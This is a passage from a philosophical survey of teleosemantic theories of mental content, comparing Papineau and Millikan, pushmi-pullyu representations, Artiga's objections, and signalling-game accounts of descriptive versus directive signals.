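Ned Block objected to Papineau that some beliefs are useful because they are false. Suppose that natural selection has made people tend to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't be injured, even when they probably will be. The belief helps them by stopping them from flinching. If a belief's truth condition is the circumstance in which it does what selection favoured it for, then their belief would often be true even when they are injured, which is absurd.

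Papineau answers that such a belief has both the normal function of all beliefs, which is to help satisfy desires, and the special function of preventing flinching. Only the normal function fixes its content. He illustrates this with Cuthbert Coward, who cares more about avoiding a scratch than about winning. Someone persuades Cuthbert that he won't be hurt, so he joins the battle and is wounded. The belief has performed its special function, since he fought. But it hasn't helped him get what he most wanted, and it could have done so only if it had been true.

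Papineau later gives another example. Most healthy people overestimate their social standing, and he supposes, without vouching for the biology, that this has the function of making them more enterprising. If one of them enters a popularity contest to win $100, overconfidence may have led him to enter, but he will win the money only if he really is popular. Biological traits commonly have two functions, and Papineau mentions large earlobes, which may help with both hearing and cooling.

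Papineau has a reason for privileging the normal function that doesn't depend on the answer it gives him. All beliefs share this function, whatever they are about, while only a few have the function of stiffening someone's resolve. Special functions such as this also exist only because the normal one does. Selection made people decide what to do by consulting their desires, and those desires sometimes lead them away from what is good for their reproduction. A convenient false belief corrects for this. Papineau adds that the trouble is usually a desire that is too weak rather than missing. For instance, people are quick to conclude that a food is poisonous, which makes up for the tendency of hunger to outweigh the fear of poison.

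A drawback of this answer is that the history of a particular belief may not settle its content. For example, the belief that one won't be injured may have spread only because it stopped people from flinching, and never helped anybody to satisfy a desire. Papineau must then say that this belief gets its normal function from the system that produces beliefs in general.

### Papineau and Millikan compared

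Millikan takes as basic a cooperating producer and consumer and a mapping rule, and she treats a desire as a representation that some further mechanism uses. Papineau starts from the desire's own function and requires no mapping rule. When he restated his theory in terms of producers and consumers in 2016, he treated the desire itself as a consumer that uses beliefs to reach its goal. He therefore asks what must obtain for beliefs to help satisfy desires, which is narrower than Millikan's question of what must obtain for beliefs to help their users in the way they are designed to. The two questions have the same answers for beliefs about umbrellas and ice cream.

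Papineau and Millikan have also differed over how often a belief must have been true. According to Devitt, Papineau held in 1987 that a type of belief must have "had a history of usually being true", though it may usually be false now. Millikan thinks occasional success can be enough. Papineau's later discussion of monkeys that call "eagle" at almost anything suggests that he has come to agree with her, at least about alarm calls.

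The theories give different results for creatures without separate beliefs and desires. Papineau sets a modest standard for having them. An animal qualifies if its behaviour depends on how drives, such as thirst, combine with sensory states, and the same sensory state can combine with different drives. Frogs don't qualify, because separate channels of visual information control how they snap at prey, avoid obstacles and escape looming threats. Damage to a frog's visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact.

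Millikan's definitions apply to the frog without modification, and on her theory the signal that makes it snap represents frog food. Papineau has changed his mind about this signal more than once. In 1998 he held that only desires could give behaviour a definite goal, which left the signal's content unsettled. In *Is Representation Rife?* he held that the signal does have a content, but that this content depends on which system we take the signal to belong to. For the system that catches prey, it represents a fly, and for the larger system that also digests the prey, it represents a source of nutrients. By 2016 he had decided that the signal belongs only to the prey-catching system. That system has performed its function once the frog has caught an insect, even if the frog fails to swallow it, so the signal represents a flying insect.

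If the frog snaps at a nutritious pellet that someone flicks past it, its signal is true on Millikan's theory and false on Papineau's latest one. If it snaps at a flying insect with no food value, the signal is false on Millikan's theory and true on Papineau's. Papineau also gives the signal a directive content. The signal only ever prompts snapping, so we can read it as an instruction to snap as well as a report that there is something to snap at.

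## Can one state describe and direct at once?

Millikan thinks that many representations both describe and direct, as the frog's signal does. In 1995 she named them pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's *Doctor Dolittle* stories. Each is a single state, not a conjunction of a descriptive representation and a directive one. In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), she described how separate beliefs and desires could have developed from such states.

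### The hen's food call

Millikan's main example is the hen's food call. Chicks respond to it because responding led earlier chicks to food, which nourished them, and Millikan assumes that selection favoured the call for no other effect on chicks. On that assumption, its directive content is "come here now and eat". Coming to the hen helped those earlier chicks only if there was food where she was calling, so the call also has the descriptive content "there is food here now".

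The two contents differ because one is about what the chicks are to do and the other is about what is on the ground. Like a bee dance, the call can therefore be true but unsatisfied, for instance when a passing hawk keeps the chicks under a bush. Bee dances also show the difference when two bees dance differently at the same time. Millikan notes that the dances don't conflict as descriptions, because there may be nectar in both places, but no bee can fly to both at once.

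Whether the hen's food call both describes and directs also depends on what happens inside the chick. Millikan assumes that the call directly causes the chick to run, and that where it runs depends on where the hen calls. On this assumption, the chick doesn't first form a belief that there is food by the hen, then call up a desire to eat, and then work out that it should go there. A child who hears "There's cake in the kitchen" may also come and eat, but that sentence only describes, and the child could have used the information in other ways. If chicks used the food call this flexibly, it would not be a pushmi-pullyu representation. Millikan says only that her assumption about chicks is reasonable.

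### Are such states more primitive than beliefs and desires?

On Millikan's assumptions, the content of the hen's call isn't a conjunction, even though we need two English sentences to state it. Someone who understands a conjunction can use either half alone. For example, a person who hears "There's food here, so come and eat" can ignore the invitation and remember where the food is. The chick can't do this, because it has no state that represents only the food and none that represents only the eating.

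English translations of the frog's signal are only approximate. Millikan argues that the signal doesn't quite mean "There's a fly here now", because the frog has no contrasting signal for the absence of a fly or the presence of a cat. She also denies that it quite means "Quick, snap here now". She thinks that to understand such a state, we should describe how the animal's system of representations works instead of looking for a translation.

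Millikan argues that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than pure descriptions and pure directives. Pure descriptions and pure directives are useful only in combination with each other, so an animal needs some capacity for practical inference (working out what to do from what it wants and believes) before it can use either. The chick needs no such capacity. Millikan adds that storing facts with no immediate use, or having goals that one doesn't yet know how to pursue, is more advanced still. Structures that do several jobs also tend to evolve before specialised structures that divide those jobs among them. Millikan therefore expects beliefs and desires to have appeared after pushmi-pullyu representations.

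Millikan's own discussion of drives in *Some Different Ways to Think* suggests that this argument requires too much. She describes how a newborn rat pup that feels a nipple against its face turns and sucks whether or not it is hungry, just as a frog with a full stomach goes on snapping at flies. A few days later, hunger controls the pup's response. The signal from the nipple then has only the potential to direct when the pup is full, so Millikan calls it a "pushmi-possible-pullyu". Hunger itself still has a descriptive side, since it indicates that the pup is short of food. But according to the standard view that Millikan reports, some drives arise without any sensory input, either as an animal matures or at regular intervals. She suggests that these might count as pure goal signals.

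A drive of this kind would be a pure directive, but it works by switching on other responses, as hunger does in the rat pup. This combines a goal with a fact much more simply than inference does. So practical inference may be necessary for states as flexible as human beliefs and desires, which we can combine in new ways, but a state can be purely directive without it.

There is probably a series of stages between the hen's call and human thought. Shea (2008), in *R.G. Millikan, Varieties of Meaning*, credits Millikan's book with describing some of them. He thinks philosophers had neglected these stages because they tended to treat all representation as alike. Danón (2016), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, uses Millikan's work to describe a stage beyond the rat pup's. A chimpanzee may use a leaf as a sponge, a napkin or a cushion, depending on what it needs.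 Danón suggests that it has several pushmi-pullyu representations of the leaf, each linking one possible use to one action. A belief about the leaf would be different because it could combine with any desire to which the leaf was relevant.

### Perception, intentions and norms

Millikan expects people to have kept pushmi-pullyu representations wherever these work as well as separate beliefs and desires would. She finds likely cases in perception, thought and language. In some the two contents differ, as they do in the hen's call, and in others they coincide:

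| Example | What it describes | What it directs |
|---|---|---|
| Hen's food call | There is food here now | Come here and eat |
| Sight of a step | There is a step at this height and distance | Put your foot there |
| Intention to see the dentist | I will see the dentist | See the dentist |
| "We don't eat peas with our fingers" | People here don't eat peas with their fingers | Don't eat peas with your fingers |
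| "You will report at 6 a.m." | You will report at 6 a.m. | Report at 6 a.m. |
| "The meeting is adjourned" | The chair has closed the meeting, and the proceedings will now end | End the proceedings |

The sight of the step is an example of what the psychologist James J. Gibson called perceiving an affordance, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer an animal. Millikan argues that representing such a possibility is directive because doing so would be pointless if it never led the animal to act on it. This reason alone is not enough, because it also applies to beliefs that only describe. There would be little point in believing that a window opens from the inside if nobody with that belief ever opened a window. Her better reason is that when someone walks downstairs, the height of a step directly affects how the foot moves, much as the place of the hen's call affects where the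 chicks run. This fits perception that is guiding a movement, but it fits less well when we merely notice that we could sit on any of twenty chairs, since nothing directs us to sit on all of them. At most these perceptions have the potential to direct, like the signal from the nipple when the pup is full.

Intentions are directive because they do their job when they lead to the intended action. Many philosophers think that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing they will do it. Millikan offers a biological explanation of this. Someone who intends to see the dentist on Tuesday already has a representation of what they are going to do, and they need to take the visit into account when they plan the rest of the week. It would be wasteful for the brain to make a second representation with the same content, so it uses the first one again as a description.

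Here the two contents coincide, so the intention is both satisfied and true if the person sees the dentist, and neither if they don't. But this makes the case quite unlike the hen's call. The call gets both contents from the chick's response, which is supposed to have a certain result and needs food to be there. An intention has two different uses, since one mechanism acts on it and another relies on it in planning. Anscombe's shopping list could also have two uses, if one person took it to the shop and another read it to find out what there would be for dinner.

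An intention is also not primitive in Millikan's sense. People often form intentions by practical inference and use them as premises when they plan. The claim that one state both describes and directs is also harder to defend when people don't expect to do what they intend. Someone may intend to give up smoking, expect to fail, and book a course of treatment for next month in case they do. The plan then relies on a prediction that contradicts the intention, so the prediction must be a separate state. Millikan could accept this as an exception, because she presents her claim as a hypothesis about the brain and not as an analysis of the word "intention". She cites evidence from the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod that imagining a movement and performing it partly involve the same area of the brain. This makes it more plausible that one state could both picture an action and direct it, but we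 can also imagine doing things we don't expect to do.

Millikan suggests that people also think of social norms without separating what people do from what they should do. She proposes that this helps people coordinate. If everyone thinks "we drive on the right", the same thought leads each driver to keep right and to expect others to do so. Thinking this way could equally spread customs that coordinate nothing, such as those about eating peas, and Millikan points out that people do pass on many customs blindly.

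When a norm applies only to people in a certain role, the same thought may direct those people and merely inform others. Millikan's examples include a line in a university catalogue, "Professors will hold office hours every day during registration week". Students learn from it what to expect, and professors also learn what to do. The descriptive and directive contents therefore coincide only for the professors.

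Millikan's evidence for this way of thinking is thin. A tendency to copy other people and a separate belief about what they usually do would also explain why customs spread. And people can easily separate the descriptive content from the directive one when they have reason to, as when someone says that everybody on this road speeds but nobody should. Millikan allows for this by adding that modern people also have more sophisticated ways of thinking about norms. That is plausible, but it makes her original suggestion hard to test.

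### Orders and performatives

Officers and parents often give orders in the form of statements. Millikan holds that the function of "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" is to give the hearer an intention directly, without a prior desire or practical inference. If intentions are pushmi-pullyu representations, so is an order meant to produce one. A rival explanation is that the sentence only describes, and the hearer works out from the situation that the speaker means it as an order. Millikan replies that describing and directing are both part of the sentence form's conventional use, because people keep using it this way partly because it does both.

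This reply depends on her view that words and sentence forms have functions of their own. Shea doubts that selection acts on them steadily enough to give them functions independent of their users' purposes. If he is right, the officer's purpose, rather than the sentence's function, may make the utterance an order. The hen's call doesn't raise this difficulty, because biological selection can account for both the call and the chicks' response.

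Performatives are utterances that do what they describe, as when the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned". They are puzzling if we treat them as ordinary descriptions. Suppose the chair says this and everyone carries on and debates three more motions. In one sense the meeting was adjourned, so the sentence was true, but we are also somewhat inclined to say it wasn't. Millikan explains this by giving the sentence two truth conditions. The first is that the chair has made the conventional move of adjourning the meeting, which requires only that the right person says the words at the right time. The second is that the proceedings then end, as the sentence leads people to expect. The sentence also directs the people present to end the proceedings, so its directive content matches the second truth condition but not the first.

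Her other example shows the reverse case, in which the descriptive content is false but the directive content is satisfied. If a homeowner with no authority over the road puts up a sign reading "This road is legally closed", the sign is false, because nobody has closed the road. But if the homeowner meant it as a performative and drivers obey it, the road will be as empty as the sign led people to expect, and the sign's directive content will be satisfied.

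This explains well why we are pulled in two directions about the adjourned meeting, but it doesn't show that performatives are primitive. A member who arrives late and hears "The meeting is adjourned" may use only the descriptive part, concluding that she has missed a vote. Millikan claims that performatives have both contents by convention, which could be true even though people can easily separate them. She is more hesitant about words such as "rude", which seem both to describe behaviour and to encourage an attitude to it, because she doubts that describing and directing are enough to explain what an attitude is. But she argues that these words are at least closely related to pushmi-pullyu representations, and she suggests that the thoughts they produce may be pushmi-pullyu representations.

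### Does the state only describe?

Artiga remarks that the core of the teleosemantic theory seems most naturally to give representations only descriptive content. We could then say that the hen's call represents food and that chicks simply have a fixed tendency to go to the place where they hear it. This threatens Millikan's argument that pure descriptions must come later, since a chick with a fixed response needs no representation of a goal in order to use one. (Artiga also argues that Millikan's definitions would make all representations pushmi-pullyu, which is a separate problem.)

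Millikan can reply that the call meets her definition of a directive because it has the function of guiding the chicks to a certain place. This is correct, but it doesn't tell us what we gain by adding directive content to the descriptive kind. Directive content might distinguish signals that descriptive content cannot. Suppose hens had two food calls, one that brought the chicks running and one that made them wait. If each was useful only when there was food, saying that both represent food would not distinguish them. However, selection would probably not have favoured two responses unless the circumstances differed in some way. Perhaps waiting helped only when the food was not yet safe to eat, in which case the calls would also differ in descriptive content. For a creature with one fixed response to each signal, the accounts with and without directive content predict the same behaviour,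 and the choice between them depends on how useful it is to have a theory that treats signals and desires alike.

Evidence about behaviour is more useful for deciding whether an animal has separate beliefs and desires, but the effect of hunger isn't enough to show that it does. Danón considers an animal that takes food when hungry and leaves it when full, and asks how a chimpanzee watching it might predict its behaviour. The chimpanzee might credit the animal with the same description, "food there", each time, but with different desires. Danón accepts that this is possible but prefers a simpler account, in which the chimpanzee credits the animal with one pushmi-pullyu representation and treats hunger as a switch that turns on the representation's directive side. We face the same choice when we describe the animal ourselves.

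Danón proposes an experiment in which chimpanzees watch a video of another chimpanzee that has either just tasted unpleasantly flavoured grapes or tried and failed to get a grape. The viewers then see it choose between grapes and a toy. Experimenters measure how long the viewers look at each choice, since they should look longer at one they didn't expect. If the viewers' expectations depended on what had happened earlier, they would not be assuming that the sight of a grape always leads to the same action. This result would still not show whether they thought of hunger as a switch or as a desire with its own content.

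Better evidence for separate beliefs would come from an animal that used information for a new purpose. Suppose a chimpanzee has used leaves only to soak up water, but the first time it needs to cover a sharp stone, it fetches a leaf without trial and error. A fixed set of links between leaves and actions would not include this new use, so the chimpanzee more likely has a description of the leaf that it can combine with different goals.

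Storing information for later doesn't by itself show that the information is purely descriptive. Millikan mentions evidence that a dance first leads a watching bee to mark the nectar's position on an inner map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, Millikan counts the mark itself as a pushmi-pullyu representation. But bees ignore dances that direct them to a known lake, which suggests that they check a dance against other information before acting on it. If so, dance and flight are linked less directly than the hen's call and the chicks' response are supposed to be.

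Millikan now thinks that humans may have been the first animals to collect facts with no known use. In *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's ‘The Origin of Declarative Thought’*, Springle objects that other animals also explore their surroundings to find things they only might need. Springle reads Millikan as holding that purely factual thought depends on language, which would rule it out for other animals. But in *Reply to Alison Springle*, Millikan (2025) writes that she is no longer sure of any argument that language had to come before such thought or with it. Evidence from animals without language could therefore bear on the question. For example, a rat that learned its way around a barn while looking for grain might later use what it had learned to escape from a cat. If it escaped by a route it had never taken before, its success would be explained by a stored description of the barn rather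 than a stored instruction for reaching grain.

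## Does the theory make every representation both descriptive and directive?

A rat that escapes from a cat by using what it learned while looking for grain seems to have a purely descriptive representation of the barn. In 2014 Artiga argued that Millikan's definitions rule this out because they imply that every representation, including human beliefs and desires, must both describe and direct.

### Artiga's argument

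One of Artiga's examples is the red-backed salamander. When the water around a salamander smells of garter snake, an internal state makes the animal forage less. This helped earlier salamanders only when a predator was nearby, since otherwise they missed chances to eat and mate. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore describes a predator as nearby and directs the salamander to forage less. That is plausible for a salamander, but Artiga thinks the same reasoning applies to any representation:

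1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer whose functions fit together.
2. There is always some condition that we have to mention to explain how the consumer performed its functions.
3. The representation is always supposed to make the consumer produce some effect or set of effects.
4. A representation describes whatever condition explains its consumer's success in this way.
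5. A representation directs its consumer to produce whatever effects it is supposed to make the consumer produce.

It follows that every representation both describes and directs. Artiga holds that this must be true of any possible representation, because teleosemanticists want to explain what representation is, as chemists explain what water is. He grants that someone might accept that all actual representations happen to have both kinds of content. But if every possible representation must have both, then Anna's belief that there is ice cream in the fridge is also an instruction, her desire for ice cream is also a report, and no creature could have a belief that only describes or a desire that only directs.

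This would also undermine a reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations, which is that they could help explain how clearly directive states, such as orders and desires, arose. On this explanation, simple states already had a directive side, and pure directives appeared when it separated from the descriptive side. Artiga objects that the two sides can't have separated if every representation must have both. He therefore sees no advantage in positing them over what he calls the Simple Account, on which the salamander's state only describes, and the animal responds to it by foraging less. He leaves open whether we should give up pushmi-pullyu representations or revise the rest of the theory. Either way, he thinks his argument explains why Millikan finds them almost everywhere, from animal signals to human intentions.

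### Helping and making

A representation is probably not always supposed to make its consumer produce some effect. A producer has the function of helping its consumer, but we can help people without making them do anything in particular. A street map, for example, is supposed to help people get where they are going, but it is not supposed to send them to any particular place. Perhaps a belief similarly helps the mechanisms that use it.

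Artiga gives three answers. He argues that helping a consumer can only mean helping it perform its functions, so a representation that helps must help the consumer do something. He points out that anyone who believes in pushmi-pullyu representations already accepts that many representations are supposed to make their consumers act. Finally, he argues that a representation without definite effects would have no definite truth condition. We find out what a belief describes by asking what its consumer needed in order to succeed, and we can't answer that without knowing what the consumer was supposed to do.

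The appeal to pushmi-pullyu representations shows only that some representations are supposed to have particular effects, which nobody in this debate denies. The other two answers show that whenever a belief helps, it helps to do something, but it doesn't follow that there is one thing the belief is always supposed to get done. Anna's belief that there is ice cream in the fridge helps her to eat it when she wants some, and to save it during a power cut. We can identify the task on each occasion, and so work out that there has to be ice cream in the fridge, but her desires set these tasks. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes Millikan's distinction in similar terms. A descriptive sign helps the consumer to perform the consumer's own task, whereas with a directive sign the consumer's task is to make the world match the sign.

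### Many possible responses

Artiga could reply that we should combine these tasks and treat the belief as an instruction to do one of them. Several teleosemanticists would resist this, because they think a state directs only if it is tied to a particular response. In a passage that Artiga quotes, Papineau wrote in 2003 that when a state is no longer devoted to any specific behaviour, "it will cease to have any imperative content". Millikan wrote in 2004 that when an animal represents the properties of objects without a purpose settled in advance, its representations aren't pushmi-pullyu. In 2003, Kim Sterelny used the term "response breadth" for the lack of a tight link to specific responses. According to Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Sterelny took response breadth as a fallible sign that a state describes rather than directs. Philosophers call states that aren't tied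 to one behaviour "decoupled".

We can't tell which states are decoupled just by counting the responses each can produce. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever when a light comes on, but does so only when it is hungry. The sight of the light has two possible results, and Artiga notes that Millikan would still call it a pushmi-pullyu representation. Artiga suggests that what matters is how automatic the response is. But Shea finds it hard to see how we could apply this test to mechanisms inside the brain, where no process involves the animal deliberating.

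Artiga's main objection is that decoupled states also have effects they are supposed to produce. He imagines beavers that respond to a tail slap in different ways. Some hide, some run away, some attack the predator, some guard the burrow, and some stop to consider what to do. The slap still represents danger, because each of these responses helped only when there was a predator. To find this common condition, we had to decide which responses to look at. So the slap is supposed to prompt a definite set of responses, and by Artiga's principle it directs the beavers to produce one of them.

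Shea replies that a long disjunction such as "hide or run or attack or guard the burrow or think" explains nothing. We explain a beaver's survival by saying that it hid, not that it did one of five things. He adds that no plausible account of how a system works would include a stage that represents such a miscellaneous fact. He makes these points in defence of his own theory, which does not appeal to consumers, but he thinks Millikan could say something similar. She looks for the most immediate explanation of how a consumer succeeded, and a disjunction of everything it might have done is unlikely to be part of that explanation.

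Shea also objects that Artiga's proposal would give very many representations the same directive content, but this is less convincing. The actions that work when there is ice cream in the fridge are different from those that work when there is an umbrella in the closet, so Artiga could assign a different set to each belief. However, the actions in a set share only the fact that they work when the belief is true. We would have to specify the belief's directive content by stating its truth condition and adding "do something for which this matters", and that instruction would add no information about the belief.

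### The missing mapping rule

Millikan replied in 2023 that Artiga had misunderstood her theory and left out central features that are incompatible with his argument. For example, he doesn't mention the mapping rule in his five claims. On her theory, the effects that a directive representation is supposed to produce must also vary with the representation according to that rule, as where the chicks run varies with where the hen calls.

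No such rule connects Anna's belief with her actions. Suppose she learns that someone has moved the ice cream to the garage freezer. If she wants to eat it, she will go to the garage, and if she is trying to give it up, she will stay away. Where she goes depends on the belief and the desire together, so we can't pair the belief on its own with anything she is supposed to do. Her belief is therefore purely descriptive, even though it has helped produce many actions.

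This reply creates a problem for Millikan. She claims that perceiving a possibility for action is directive, and Artiga cites this as evidence that, even on her view, a state can be directive without being tied to one response. If Millikan keeps the claim, it is hard to see why Anna's belief isn't directive too, since it also presents Anna with possibilities for action. Millikan would do better to limit the claim to perception that is guiding a movement.

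### Do desires also describe?

Artiga argues more briefly that every directive representation must also be descriptive. A consumer can do what it is supposed to do only in certain circumstances, and on his reading of the theory the representation describes those circumstances. For example, the state in the motor cortex that raises an arm works only if nobody is holding the arm down, so it would seem to describe the arm as free.

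The mapping rule excludes this too. The command to lower the arm also requires the arm to be free, and neither command varies with whether the arm is free. Both commands are therefore purely directive, for the same reason that the beaver's slap represents nothing about oxygen.

Desires are a harder case because they do vary with something that matters to the person. Millikan holds that the system that produces desires is supposed to produce ones whose fulfilment would be beneficial. So perhaps the desire to stay dry also describes staying dry as good for the person. A bee dance describes nectar because it is supposed to vary with where the nectar is and is useful only if there is some. We could say much the same about the desire, which is supposed to vary with whether staying dry would benefit the person and is useful only if it would.

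Millikan could answer by considering only what the consumer needs for its own activities. The bees that watch a dance are supposed to collect nectar, which they can't do if there isn't any. The mechanisms that act on the desire to stay dry are supposed to get the person under cover, which they can do whether or not this benefits the person. On this view, the benefit explains why people have such desires but isn't part of what any desire represents. This restriction is reasonable, but it depends on being able to say where a consumer's own task ends, which is often unclear in simple animals. If the bees' task were only to fly to the right place, they wouldn't need nectar there, and the dance would lose its descriptive content.

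### Is there a real boundary?

Someone might avoid Artiga's conclusion by saying that only basic representations are pushmi-pullyu. Artiga replies that whatever makes a representation basic would have to be objective and explain why its content is different. For example, the fact that basic representations are usually about concrete things wouldn't explain why they also direct. He adds that Millikan sees a continuous series from chemical messengers in the body to human thoughts. She compares calling the simplest of these representations to calling zero a number. She also counts some sophisticated cases as pushmi-pullyu, such as the remark about eating peas, so simplicity can't explain the difference in content.

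But the mapping rule provides a suitable feature. A representation is directive if its consumers have kept responding to it because it guided them to produce results that varied with it in a regular way. Whether this happened depends on history, not on how we describe the animal. This feature also explains the difference in content, because Millikan defines directive content by such results. Both simple and sophisticated representations can have it. There may still be borderline cases, such as the rat whose response to the light depends on hunger, and a continuous series is bound to contain some.

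Millikan can therefore answer Artiga's argument by keeping the mapping rule, applying it to effects as well as conditions, and limiting the relevant conditions to those that the consumer needs for its own task. The five claims alone do not show that pure beliefs and desires are impossible.

### How could the two roles have separated?

Artiga is right, however, that this doesn't explain how pure beliefs and desires arose. He complains that teleosemanticists give examples of pure representations without describing a mechanism that could separate the two kinds of content. The problem gets worse if only coupled states direct, because desires, like beliefs, aren't tied to one behaviour. Shea reports a proposal by the philosopher Carolyn Price that better fits desires such as the desire to stay dry. In 2001 she argued that a state directs only if selection favoured it for producing one outcome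 through different behaviours in different circumstances.

Shea describes how a brain could separate descriptive and directive roles without anything like human reasoning. In a task that Mante and colleagues studied in 2013, a stimulus has a colour and a direction of motion, and the context determines which of these features indicates whether responding left or right will earn a reward. In the prefrontal cortex, one state represents the context and another represents both the colour and the motion. The brain combines them into a third state that drives the response. Shea holds that the first two states only describe, while the third only directs. The third state carries some information about the stimulus, for instance that it is either mostly red or mostly moving left, but that information doesn't help explain how the system earns its rewards.

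Something similar could have happened to a signal like the hen's call. Suppose chicks evolved to run to the hen only when no hawk was in sight, then only when they were hungry, and so on. With each added condition, the state the call produces in a chick would become less closely linked to running, and the state that makes the chick run would become less closely linked to food. Eventually the first state would be purely descriptive and the second purely directive. This is speculation, but it requires only that evolution keep adding conditions to a fixed response, which is easier than evolving practical inference all at once.

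This explains pure commands better than it explains goals, which an animal can have before it knows how to reach them. Shea suggests another source for some goals. If a rat has often seen a light come on just before food arrives, it will learn to do whatever turns the light on, even if no food follows while it is learning. He takes this as strong evidence that a state that once only described the light can acquire the function of getting the rat to turn it on. In that case, the state gains a directive role in addition to its descriptive one, without the two roles having to separate from an earlier state that combined them.

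Human desires have other features that a full account would need to explain. According to Shea, Millikan's 2004 test for a pure directive is that the animal can detect when it has reached its goal and then stops. People can also want something they have just believed to be absent, and can decide which of several desires to act on first. Shea argues that a state can be purely directive without any of these features. Motor commands support his view, since a command to move the arm can direct the muscles without a separate check on whether the arm has moved.

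Another argument for pushmi-pullyu representations doesn't depend on Millikan's theory of content. The salamander adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings without inferring what to do from a fact and a goal, and a single state that both describes the surroundings and directs the behaviour would explain how. If Millikan's theory couldn't allow for such states alongside pure beliefs, that might be a flaw in the theory. The argument is much weaker for people, who can usually separate the fact from the instruction and reason with either one. The salamander's lack of inference is also a reason to regard its state as at best a borderline representation.

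The Simple Account explains the salamander's behaviour equally well, but its supporters still need a definition of directive content for desires and motor commands. If they adopt one like Millikan's, it will also apply to the salamander's state. They could exclude the salamander by requiring several routes to the same result, as Price does, but Shea points out that this would also leave motor commands without directive content.

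## Is a tight link to action what makes a signal an instruction?

Several philosophers have replied to Artiga that a state is directive only if it is closely tied to a particular response. Signalling games, which are mathematical models of very simple communication, let us measure how closely a signal is tied to the world and to behaviour.

### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis devised signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how conventions could arise. In the simplest game, the world is in one of two states, and only the sender can see which. The sender sends one of two signals, and the receiver, who sees only the signal, performs one of two acts. Each act is right for one of the states. Both players get the same payoff if the receiver performs the right act, and nothing otherwise.

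The players can learn a code without agreeing on one beforehand. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes one way. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal it stands for. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act it stands for. Both put their balls back, and if the round was a success, each adds another ball of the kind they drew. Over many rounds, each signal can become associated with one state and one act. Lewis had assumed that the players were rational, but according to the *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Skyrms later showed that natural selection can produce the same result in creatures much simpler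 than humans.

Suppose a signal correlates with both the presence of a leopard and the act of climbing a tree. We could translate it as "There's a leopard" or as "Climb a tree". Lewis called signals that fit both translations neutral. In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms distinguished the information a signal carries about states from the information it carries about acts, and held that signals ordinarily carry both. In *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, Franke (2012) similarly observes that the meanings evolving in Lewis's games seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives. This view fits the hen's food call, but it doesn't explain how a report differs from an order.

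### Who works out what to do?

Lewis suggested that whether a signal is directive or descriptive depends on who has to deliberate. It is directive if the sender must work out what is to be done and the receiver must simply do it, and descriptive if the sender only passes on what it has seen and the receiver must work out what to do. Huttegger (2007) built this suggestion into a game in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*. He counts any information processing that leads to an output as deliberation, so even a cell can deliberate.

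In Huttegger's game, the players get a payoff only if the receiver performs the right act and the right player deliberates. That player is the sender in one state and the receiver in the other. In his simulations, the evolving populations always eventually met both requirements, with one directive signal and one descriptive one. He then changed the game so that players who swapped roles still got half the payoff. About 80% of the simulations ended as before, and in the rest one player always deliberated and the other never did.

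Huttegger applies the idea to California ground squirrels, which seem to have one alarm call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground. But the squirrels sometimes give the "bird" call when a ground predator is close, and the "ground" call when a bird is far away. He suggests that the first call directs listeners to hide at once, while the second informs them of a danger they have time to think about. The observations suggest that the calls don't simply stand for kinds of predator, but they fit just as well with the view that both calls describe how close the danger is.

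Deliberation also seems the wrong test for human orders. Someone told to find a hotel may have to think hard about how to do it, but has still received an instruction. Ward even requires that a directive representation be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours. And a driver who hears "There's ice ahead" may brake without thinking, although the sentence only describes. Huttegger could reply that the person looking for a hotel deliberates only about the means, because the speaker has already chosen the end. That is reasonable, but it distinguishes the order from a report by the result the order is supposed to have, rather than by how much the receiver deliberates.

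In 2011, the philosopher Kevin Zollman raised a different objection, that each signal in Huttegger's game still goes with exactly one state and exactly one act. Zollman thought that a descriptive signal should reveal the state without revealing the act, and a directive signal should do the reverse.

### Measuring the link

We can state Zollman's idea in terms of mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If *X* has several possible values *x*, each with probability *p*(*x*), our uncertainty about *X* is

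*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The mutual information between a signal *M* and *X* is

*I*(*M*; *X*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *M*),

where *H*(*X* | *M*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once we know the signal. If the signal reveals how a fair coin landed, it carries 1 bit about the coin. If heads and tails are still equally likely, it carries 0 bits.

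Zollman's own game has one sender and two receivers who must do different things. For example, Bea might guard the east gate of a town and Carl the west gate. If attackers come from the east, Bea should fight and Carl should fetch help, and if they come from the west, the guards should swap tasks. A lookout could shout "East!" to both guards. If we know that a guard heard "East!" but not which guard, we know where the attackers are but not whether that guard will fight, so "East!" is descriptive on Zollman's test. The lookout could instead shout "Fight!" to one guard and "Fetch help!" to the other. If we know only that one of them heard "Fight!", we know what that guard will do but not where the attackers are, so "Fight!" is directive.

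The same contrast can arise inside one animal. Suppose an animal is standing in a pond. The water may be warm or cold (*S*), and the animal may be overheated or chilled (*C*). *S* and *C* are independent, and each has two equally likely values. A chilled animal should stay in warm water and an overheated one should stay in cold water. Otherwise, the animal should get out. If warm and overheated count as 1, and cold and chilled as 0, the animal should stay exactly when *S* and *C* differ (*S* XOR *C*).

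In one version of the animal, a skin sensor sends a signal equal to *S*, the water's temperature. The movement system combines this signal with the body's temperature, *C*, and does *S* XOR *C*. The signal carries 1 bit about the water but 0 bits about the act, because an animal in warm water is equally likely to stay or leave, depending on *C*. In another version, an earlier mechanism computes *S* XOR *C* and sends the result to the movement system, which simply acts on it. This signal carries 1 bit about the act but 0 bits about the water, because the animal stays in warm water as often as in cold. So the first signal seems to be descriptive and the second directive.

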